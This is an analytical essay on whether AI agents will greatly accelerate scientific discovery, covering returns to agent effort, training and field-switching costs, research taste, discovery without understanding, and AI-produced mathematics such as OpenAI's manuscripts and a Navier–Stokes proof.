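They could still disagree about the value of many small discoveries. If progress in a field depends on one hard problem, such as finding the cause of a disease, solving a thousand easier ones may not help much. Smith's version works best where useful questions are plentiful and mostly independent. For instance, it would work well for finding which of thousands of existing drugs might treat each rare disease, if somebody could run the tests.

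Naam also cites evidence that increasing agent activity increases research by a much smaller proportion, even when people use the agents for many different tasks. Per person, OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

Taken literally, the two figures imply a λ of about 0.1. At that value, ten times as many agents would make growth only 26% faster at first, and eventually make technology 7% better. But tokens are a poor measure of research effort. The median researcher at OpenAI used agents only modestly at the start of the year, so the 124-fold increase started from a small number.

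OpenAI's figures on working time give a more sensible estimate. Agents worked 3.1 days for each day of human work, so total effort was at most about four times what the people supplied alone. If that fourfold increase produced 1.6 times the experiments, λ is about a third, and having ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology about 25% better.

Even this is a rough guess. An agent's day may be worth more or less than a person's, and the number of experiments doesn't directly measure discoveries. Researchers with good agents might run fewer useless experiments, in which case the count would understate their progress. But OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

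Computing power may also explain why the increase was so small. AI experiments usually involve training or testing a model, which occupies chips for hours or days, so an agent that writes the code in five minutes still has to wait for the chips. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that other scientists have a similar problem with laboratory work.

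METR's study of Anthropic, which Smith has cited against Naam, measured how fast the models improved and found a larger effect. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's central conclusions.

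The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

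A doubled pace is also compatible with quite steep diminishing returns. If Anthropic's staff use agents about as heavily as OpenAI's do, they doubled their pace with about four times the effort, which implies a λ of about 0.5. That is higher than the one-third suggested by OpenAI's experiments, but the tenfold increase would still yield an eventual gain of only 40%.

Smith doesn't dispute Naam's figures. In his introduction to Naam's essay on swarms, he writes that he isn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models, "swarm or no swarm", keep improving so steadily and impressively. In September, he had similarly predicted, in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that AI in 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion.

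The example with 100 problems shows why this is a good reply. Suppose a new model always solves the 40 easiest problems, has a 50% chance on each of the next 20, and has a 5% chance on each of the 40 that the old model could never solve. One copy now solves about 52, and a hundred copies solve nearly all 100, whereas no number of copies of the old model could have solved more than 60. But the reply also changes Smith's argument, which was that science could speed up just by adding more agents. If λ is as low as a third or a half, the boom he expects will depend much more on how fast the agents improve.

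## Faster training and easier changes of field

Smith is also optimistic because he thinks AI removes the need for long training and makes it easier to change fields. These benefits don't depend on the number of agents. He links to one study on researchers' age and another on changes of research direction, but both are about people and don't test how well AI does the same things.

### The burden of knowledge

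The phrase "burden of knowledge" comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote about the "Empty Planet"). In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he describes two ways of coping with the burden. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a smaller part of their subject. Narrow experts need colleagues who know the rest, so they work in larger teams.

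Jones found these trends in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. With each decade, inventors were about 0.6 years older at their first patent and about 6% less likely to switch fields between patents, and their teams grew by about 17%.

The delay is easier to see in great discoveries. For an earlier paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors did their most important work. The average rose by about 6 years over the twentieth century, or about 8 after adjusting for field and country of birth. Part of the rise came from an aging population, since having more 50-year-olds means more discoveries by 50-year-olds even if nobody's abilities change. Jones used census data to separate out this effect, and attributes about 5 of the 8 years to a real change in when people are productive.

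All of that change came at the start of careers. Great innovators typically became active at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. They didn't make up for the delay by achieving more later in life. Jones also found that people whose education the world wars had interrupted had to make up the missing training afterwards, which suggests that the training is necessary and that universities haven't just added years for their own convenience.

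Still, ending the delay would improve technology only modestly. If innovators are equally productive from the start of their careers until they turn 55, starting at 31 instead of 23 cuts their productive years from 32 to 24. Getting those eight years back would increase the number of active researchers by a third. In the idea production function, with a β of 3.4 and no duplicated work, this would eventually make technology about 9% better. The gain could be larger, since the lost years may be the most inventive ones, but even doubling the number of active researchers would improve technology by only about 23%.

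Narrow specialization may well do more harm, though nobody can count the discoveries people missed because they didn't know enough about a neighboring field. AI could help most with this problem, if one agent can do what now takes a team of specialists.

Agents also avoid the delay of educating each scientist separately. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, but a company has to do it only once and can then copy the model. A model's knowledge goes out of date after training, but an agent can search for newer papers and read them as it works.

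### Age and new ideas

Smith adds that long training leaves many scientists "so old that their ideas are no longer novel". He links to a paper by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, published in *Science* on 7 May 2026. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the team followed 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three works between 1960 and 2020.

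Cui and colleagues distinguish novel papers, which draw on areas that earlier papers hadn't connected, from disruptive papers, which replace older ideas. As scientists get older, their papers tend to become more novel and less disruptive. Smith's wording is therefore wrong if he uses "novel" as the paper does, although he may just mean that older scientists overturn fewer ideas.

The bigger problem for Smith is that Cui and colleagues measure age by the years since a scientist's first publication. Someone who first publishes at 24 and someone who first publishes at 32 both start at zero, so the results are about long careers and can't show what long training does to people's ideas. Jones's figures support Smith's point much better.

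The *Science* paper does suggest how experience can hold people back. The average age of the work a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of their career, or a little over three years across a 40-year career. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication. The researchers also compared preprints with the published versions and showed that older reviewers push authors to cite older work.

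Some critics doubt that the paper measures disruption at all. Its index is closely related to the one in Park and colleagues' study of declining disruptiveness. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score well on the basis of only three later papers, if two cite it without its sources and one cites it with them. They also filled in the country names missing from one of the published charts. Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries in the world, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China has 26.9%, although its researchers have almost the same average career age. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index mostly reflects citation habits, such as a preference for local references. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also re-examines the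 link with age, and suggests that the index may be weak evidence of the capacity for foundational work.

The evidence on causes is thin too. Cui and colleagues argue that American scientists began to cite older literature because mandatory retirement ended in 1994. In their comparison with Britain, the difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, suggests that disruptive people leave academia early. This can't be the whole explanation, because disruptiveness also falls with age among 64,385 scientists who stayed for 40 years or more.

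### The cost of changing fields

Smith claims that AI can "pivot" more easily than people, and links to *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and colleagues. They analysed millions of papers and patents. To measure how far a researcher had moved, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researcher had cited in recent work. The score is 0 if the mix is identical and 1 if there's no overlap. They then checked whether the new paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

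About 7% of the papers closest to their author's earlier work reach the top 5%, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The penalty for moving away from earlier work appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if each field now takes longer to learn.

Researchers may change direction because their old work was going badly, so their new papers might do poorly for reasons unrelated to the move. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew researchers from many fields toward the same problem. Even then, papers by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work did worse. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but thinks Hill and colleagues gave too little attention to the benefits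 of pivoting and to other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want.

There is some evidence of such benefits. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) studied 3 million scientists and 49 million publications from 1900 to 2020. They used an exponent to measure how quickly each scientist entered new fields as they published more. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon has an exponent of 0.72, so by his hundredth paper he would have worked in about 28 times as many fields as at his first. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with an exponent of 0.23, would have worked in only about 3 times as many.

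Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter who moved between fields most were more likely to write highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write such papers as specialists were at the start of theirs. They published fewer papers per year, and their share among new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines examined.

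These findings don't really contradict the pivot penalty. Changing fields can lower a paper's chances of success even if doing so often keeps a researcher open to new ideas. Perhaps only unusually capable people manage to keep changing fields for 40 years. The two studies could also be measuring different kinds of success, since Lin and colleagues rely on the disputed disruption index (Lin and Wu worked on the *Science* paper too), whereas the pivot study counts citations.

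AI's breadth may not make it inventive. Papers that cite more fields are less likely to be highly disruptive, and teams of generalists do better even when they draw on the same number of fields as other teams. Lin and colleagues think generalists benefit from repeatedly becoming newcomers and giving up old commitments. An agent that has read everything is never a newcomer in this sense. It learned each field from papers by the field's own members, and may have picked up their assumptions along with the facts.

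How much AI reduces the pivot penalty depends on what causes the penalty. Researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to make less use of the established combinations of knowledge in their new field, which suggests that ignorance is part of the cause. An AI agent could help a lot with that, but much less if newcomers do badly because editors and colleagues don't know them or because they no longer have the right laboratory.

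### Knowing a literature and choosing what to do next

Smith also writes that AI can "tell human scientists where the frontier lies" and save them from having to find it themselves. Current AI agents can read thousands of papers and report which results exist, which contradict each other and which questions the papers leave open. This could save months for a student or someone entering a new field.

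But a field's literature records only part of what its members know. Smith writes that people reach the frontier through "reading and conversation". In conversation they learn which experiments failed, which published results nobody trusts, and which seemingly open questions others have already given up on. Journals print little of this, so a model trained on the literature may recommend an idea because those who tried it never published their failures.

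A researcher who knows the whole frontier of a field still has to judge which part is worth exploring. Researchers call this judgement "taste". Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* (August 2026) by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would reach 60% or more about once in 30 tries, so the best model's advantage over chance is small and somewhat uncertain.

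The gap between 60% and 77% also matters more when there are many options. In a knockout contest among 64 proposals, where a judge compares two at a time and tries to pick the better one, the best proposal has to survive six rounds. A judge who is right 77% of the time will pick it in about 21% of contests, one who is right 60% of the time in about 5%, and one who guesses in under 2%. Real comparisons wouldn't all be equally hard, but research involves long chains of such choices.

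Newer models haven't obviously closed the gap. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it, although models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming in the meantime. A score slightly below chance may be bad luck on so few pairs, but a much lower one would mean that the model consistently picks what experts reject.

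TASTE is limited because it measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would have worked. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The experts' judgement is also uncertain, since humans match the labels only about three-quarters of the time and AI safety is a young field without an agreed record of successes. Models might do better in chemistry or mathematics.

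Poor taste also matters less when ideas are quick and inexpensive to test. Nobody needs to choose between the 64 proposals if a program can test them all overnight, but someone with poor judgment will waste most of the budget if each test takes a laboratory a year. Smith's claim about training is therefore stronger for fields in which agents can check their own ideas. In other fields, people will probably keep choosing the questions for a while, as OpenAI's researchers still do, and they will need years of experience to choose well.

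### Whether AI narrows research

In a study that *Nature* published early in 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans found that scientists who use AI concentrate on fewer topics. This is the opposite of what one might expect if AI makes it easier to change direction. According to Physics World, they examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. They used a language model to identify the papers whose research used AI.

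Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* adds that their papers appeared nearly 20% more often in top-quartile journals. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where many papers overlap but few build on one another.

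A 5% narrower range is a small loss next to a tripling of output, if AI really caused the tripling. The drop in engagement is more worrying for Smith's argument. Researchers who don't follow each other's work are more likely to duplicate it, which lowers λ. It would also worsen the problem that Chu and Evans found in crowded fields, where new ideas struggle to get noticed. (James Evans co-wrote that study, the *Science* paper on age and this one, so they come partly from the same person's research programme.)

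The numbers are associations. Scientists who take up AI early may already be more ambitious or better funded, in which case they would have published more anyway. Selection could also explain the narrowing, because machine learning needs a lot of data and popular topics tend to have the most.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known counterexample, because it drew researchers towards less-studied proteins. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cites, suggests that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known structures. The likely reason is that DeepMind published predictions for some 200 million proteins, including obscure ones. This removed much of the advantage of studying popular proteins, since a scientist who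 chose an unpopular one might previously have had to spend months finding out its shape.

The effect of an AI tool depends on which research it makes easier. A method that works only where others have already collected data will attract researchers to those areas. AlphaFold instead drew researchers to many neglected proteins, but it is one tool in one part of biology, while Hao and colleagues' average covers six whole sciences.

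Neither result applies directly to the agents of 2026. In Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell notes that Hao and colleagues looked for explicit use of AI tools, for example to analyse data, and not for scientists who got help from a chatbot. Most of the papers they studied, which span 45 years, also predate capable language models. An agent can read, write code and suggest hypotheses in fields that have no large dataset, which removes one probable reason for the narrowing.

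Farrell nevertheless expects language models to make it worse. He compares academic papers to a musical genre. Once somebody finds a format that gets past reviewers, others copy it, and language models are very good at copying formats. His example is the survey experiment in political science, in which researchers show different groups of people different wordings of a question. These experiments quickly produce publishable claims about cause and effect, but in Farrell's view most of the results are mediocre. The political scientist Andy Hall has suggested that one academic using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could write thousands of empirical papers a year.

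Farrell also claimed that language models are remarkably poor at producing anything new and useful. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made this part of his argument outdated, but his point about incentives still stands because it doesn't depend on the models being unoriginal. Scientists who need publications will ask for publishable papers, and if thousands of them ask the same few models the same question, they may well get similar suggestions. An agent has no career to protect and will work on an unfashionable protein as readily as a famous one, but the people who instruct it still have to apply for grants, which can influence what they ask it to study.

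## Discovery without human understanding

Besides offering more agents and quicker training, AI can do things human researchers can't do "even in groups", according to Smith's subtitle. In earlier essays, he gave two reasons for believing this, and they imply very different kinds of science.

*Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI adds a computer's speed and memory to roughly human-level reasoning. Noahpinion gives the four-colour theorem as an early example of what speed can do. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without neighbouring countries sharing one. In the 1970s mathematicians reduced it to a very large number of cases, and a computer checked them all. People couldn't have done the checking, but they understood the question, the strategy and the answer. A physicist who commented on the essay describes something similar. He asks a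 model whether a concept exists in other disciplines, gets a list of fields that use it under other names, and can then read about each one.

Smith's other reason is that nature may contain useful patterns that people can't understand at all.

### The third magic

In *The Third Magic*, Smith (2023) describes three ways of learning about the world. The first is history, by which he means any knowledge recorded in language, such as instructions for farming or making bronze. Records allow a discovery to outlive the person who made it. The second, science, came later and added general laws. An artillery manual can hold a century of experience with one cannon, but someone who knows the laws of physics, even if they were derived from experiments with little balls, can hit a target with far less trial and error.

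Smith calls AI the "third magic" and thinks science has had trouble with language, economies and complex ecosystems because they may not follow any simple laws. He builds on a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, who showed that early machine-learning methods often predicted better than the simple models most statisticians preferred, although the methods were hard or impossible to interpret. Three Google researchers made a similar case for language in 2009, noting that an incomplete list of the rules of English grammar runs to more than 1,700 pages. Nobody has finished the list, but language models write good English without it. Smith concludes that the basic purpose of knowledge is control, and that AI can provide control where nobody can write down a law.

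In *A conversation with Claude*, Smith adds that human science depends on compression. People reduce a phenomenon to a short formula that is easy to pass on and use. An AI could find and apply patterns that can't be compressed, including some that no person would notice. He doubts that it could explain them to us, just as nobody can explain quantum mechanics to a dog.

If pessimists such as Horgan are right that scientists have found most of the great simple laws, more researchers wouldn't help much, but a new kind of discovery could, because the limit would apply only to knowledge that fits into simple laws.

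Smith doesn't treat the idea as settled. In a comment, he called the original essay an "uncritical flight of fancy", and he expects AI to struggle wherever data is sparse, as people do.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Smith's main scientific example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids in the chain and looks up similar sequences from other species. If a change at position 30 usually comes with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network uses many such clues to predict where each atom sits and to estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. It learned from more than 150,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

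A chemist can search the predicted shape for a pocket where a drug might fit, and a biologist can see whether a patient's mutation lies in an important part of the protein. Neither needs to know how the network produced the prediction. If a lot depends on the structure, a laboratory can check it.

AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein chain folds into its shape. If each link of a 100-link chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A protein can't try them all, yet many proteins fold within seconds. A theory of folding would describe the route they take. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold leaves out this route, the underlying physics, and the range of shapes a protein moves between, which is why many people still consider the folding problem unsolved.

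Walker, an astrobiologist and physicist, also argues that the missing explanation has practical consequences. AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of other amino acids, and AlphaFold can't handle proteins built from them because the data it would need doesn't exist. A good physical theory of folding should cover those proteins too, since their atoms obey the same physics.

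AlphaFold is a mild case of discovery without understanding. Any structural biologist can read its output, a list of coordinates, but we don't have the rule that connects a protein's sequence to its shape. Asimov Press's *The Legibility Problem* describes a more serious possibility, in which the results themselves use concepts that don't correspond to any human ones. Smith's comparison with the dog is about results of that kind, and AlphaFold isn't evidence that they exist.

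### How much lies beyond human groups

When *The Third Magic* came out, the economist Brad DeLong wrote that it might be the best thing he had read all year. But in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* he counts five earlier magics where Smith counts two: hands and brains that can plan the use of tools, then language, writing, exchange (which grew into markets) and science. AI might become a sixth, but he thinks it hasn't yet proved as important as the others.

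DeLong says a sixth magic would have to predict and control things far beyond the grasp of "all humans working together", and do so without simple laws. He thinks that people who talk, write and trade already form a kind of superintelligence. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, similarly says in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years.

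Smith's reasoning has a gap. He argues that some patterns are too complex for "a human" to hold in mind, but his subtitle is about groups. No single person knows how to build an airliner from raw materials, but companies can build one because it can be divided into wings, engines and software, and different people can understand each part. Smith's argument therefore requires patterns that are too complex for one mind and also can't be divided among many. A trained neural network may well contain such patterns, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that act together, but nobody has shown how common they are in nature.

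Some complex systems may also be out of reach for AI. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to simulate it step by step, so a better model doesn't help. Smith's forecast depends on there being many systems that are too complicated for simple laws but regular enough to learn from data.

Language and proteins both belong in this middle ground, but they may be unusually favourable examples. Children have to be able to learn a language, and natural selection tends to remove proteins that don't fold reliably. Both therefore had to be fairly regular, whereas no similar pressure makes an economy easy to predict.

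### What remains for scientists

If Smith is right and AI discovers a great deal that people can't understand, Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute think scientists will have more to do. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), they imagine an alien species arriving with answers to all our questions. People would first have to learn to communicate with it, then spend perhaps generations learning what it knows. In their view, technology optimizes a task but science seeks understanding, so useful answers alone don't complete the work of science. Krakauer drew the same contrast in a 2020 essay quoted by Mind Matters (2020), where he asks which kind of knowledge matters more and whether one of them impedes scientific progress.

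They support this with examples from outside science. Chess has become more popular since computers surpassed every human player, and Chess.com has more than 150 million members. People still watch runners take two hours to finish a marathon, although a fast car could cover the distance in about 12 minutes. Mechanical watches survived the arrival of more accurate quartz watches because buyers admired the skill that went into them.

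The watch and marathon analogies are weak support for a profession funded mostly by public money. People run marathons for the sake of running, but a patient doesn't care whether a person or a machine discovered the drug. Quartz watches took over ordinary timekeeping. If AI did the same to science, some people would keep doing it for its own sake, but with far fewer jobs and much smaller budgets. Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science, so they can't easily dismiss this objection.

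Chess is a better example because, as they also mention, top players now train with chess programs and play better as a result. Players can't follow all of a program's calculations, but they can try a surprising move, see what happens and gradually learn why it works. This suggests that people may be able to learn a good part of what an AI finds even if it can't explain itself, whereas Smith's dog can't learn quantum mechanics this way.

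Walker objects, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, that science has no one universal method. Automating science would seem inevitable if it were just a cycle of observing, guessing, testing and analysing, and she agrees that AI already performs many of these steps. But historically, she writes, scientists made their discoveries first and worked out the methods afterwards. An AI that carries out today's methods perfectly might therefore miss discoveries that need a new one. This is a fair warning about systems that follow a fixed procedure, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't invent a method. Even if Walker is right, existing methods applied on a vast scale could produce the few exceptional decades that Smith predicts.

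In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a milestone. But he criticizes the aims behind AI. He sees little wisdom behind its development and instead sees a "hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism" borrowed from science fiction.

A developer's motives can affect whether anybody explains a proof, though not whether the proof is correct. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who obtained the proof with Claude, published a four-page description and a version that a computer can check. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he withheld the AI's own 250,000-page written draft, which he considered "slop". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for now "we don't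 even know why the theorem is true".

OpenAI did somewhat more with its mathematical results in October. Reece's *AI-assisted science* (2026) quotes the company describing its manuscripts as "raw research data" and saying it had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. So Ball's criticism doesn't apply equally to everything AI companies do, though here OpenAI left much of the explaining to others.

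### When a lack of understanding matters

A missing explanation matters little when people can test a result directly and use it as it stands. Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it acts only in 1971. Patients relied on it for pain relief for those 70 years because anyone could see that it worked. Mathematicians can also use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof. They had already proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if".

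Not understanding a result matters much more when people want to apply it somewhere new. Kepler found that the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, is its distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, raised to the power 1.5. Suppose an AI had learned this pattern from planets alone, and somebody applied it to Io, a moon of Jupiter. Io's distance from Jupiter is 0.0028 of these units, so the pattern predicts an orbit of about 1.3 hours, but the true figure is about 42 hours. Newton's theory explains the error. The time an orbit takes also depends on the mass of the body at the centre, and the Sun is about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, so Io takes √1,047, or about 32, times as long as the pattern predicts.

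The AI could have learned the correction too if it had been given data on enough moons. Theory is most valuable where nobody has such data, as with Walker's proteins from meteorites.

The understanding needn't be human, however. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) propose turning aims such as understanding and curiosity into goals that a computer can calculate, without using humans as the standard. For instance, one could reward an AI for using what it learned from planets to predict moons it has never seen. If AI agents became good at this, human ignorance would no longer limit where a discovery could be used.

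Smith's emphasis on control raises another difficulty, because people can predict an outcome well without knowing how to change it. He describes a study by Khachiyan and colleagues, who trained neural networks on satellite images to predict economic growth in areas of the United States one or two kilometres across. The predictions accounted for 32% to 46% of the variation in growth over a decade. Smith suggests that macroeconomics could become something people can anticipate "and therefore, something we can control".

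The "therefore" is a mistake. Suppose the network has learned that places with new roads tend to grow. The roads may cause the growth, or governments may build roads where they already expect growth, in which case a road somewhere else would achieve nothing. The predictions would be equally good either way. Smith later reposted the essay with comments from GPT-5 below it that included this problem. To find out whether roads cause growth, someone has to build them in places chosen at random, or find a situation where chance did something similar. This would work even if nobody knew why roads had that effect. So control requires evidence about causes, though not always a full explanation.

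Safety is harder, because Smith expects the third magic to fail at "fundamentally unpredictable times". Testing gives only limited assurance. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Reaching the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million times takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those tested. By contrast, an engineer who understands why a bridge stands can calculate what it will do under a load that nobody has tried.

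DeLong advises using AI where feedback is quick and mistakes stay small, and demanding either theory or rigorous trials where a failure would be catastrophic. That seems right, and it is important that he accepts trials as an alternative to theory. Once chemists understood how aspirin works, they designed more selective painkillers, including Vioxx, but understanding part of the mechanism didn't make Vioxx safe. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

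Teaching suffers more slowly. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that an answer is fragile if nobody can follow the steps that led to it, because at the frontier of research a highly skilled person has to check it. As people understand a field less, checking becomes harder and more expensive. Students who learn only that a result is true won't help much in judging the next one. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first. Smith worries more broadly that people surrounded by machines they can't take apart and understand will lose the habit of reasoning about the world.

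The danger varies a lot between fields. A computer can check a formal proof (one written in code) whether or not anyone understands it, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein. Much of social science has neither kind of check. Smith imagines people in that field asking an AI questions as if it were an oracle, and getting answers that are usually right but hard to verify.

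## Mathematics, where the speedup is clearest

Mathematicians rarely need a laboratory, so an AI agent can carry out a whole research project on a computer. They also have an unusually reliable way to check the result. A formal proof, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), traces the result back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

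A formal proof in the language Lean consists of a statement written in code, followed by the steps that lead to it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. Anyone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

Automatic checking also helps developers train models. A model can try a problem many times, and the checker can pick out the attempts that worked, so nobody has to mark them by hand. Developers can then train the model to reason more as it did in those attempts.

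### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI says each result took three hours on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

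Solving one problem in 11 is a good rate for AI, because the attempts are short and can all run at once. A mathematician who spent a year on each problem would soon lose their job at that rate. If the failures also took three hours each, all the attempts together took 12,000 hours. One agent would need 500 days to do that much work, but 4,000 agents running at once could finish in three hours.

This is very close to what Smith has in mind. If each agent works on a different problem, λ should be near 1 as long as there are enough problems of similar difficulty. The cost can also be low. In August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model usage needed to solve ten open problems would have cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each.

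But when most attempts fail, even a fairly good reviewer will pass a lot of wrong papers. If a reviewer recognized all 372 good results but also passed 5% of the 3,628 failures, about 181 wrong papers would get through, making up about a third of those that passed. Formal proofs can remove nearly all such errors, but only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

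Lean code needs checking too. In the same post, Kevin Buzzard recommends checking that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. As an example of a faulty statement, he gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3, but allowing zero makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

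People would probably notice that mistake quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the paper's is easier to miss. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, and its code covers only a corollary.

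Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into code, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

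### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

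OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms and spirals inward, getting thinner and faster until its speed grows without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. But the combined flow needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's agents got past this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

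OpenAI's staff also steered the agents. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean.

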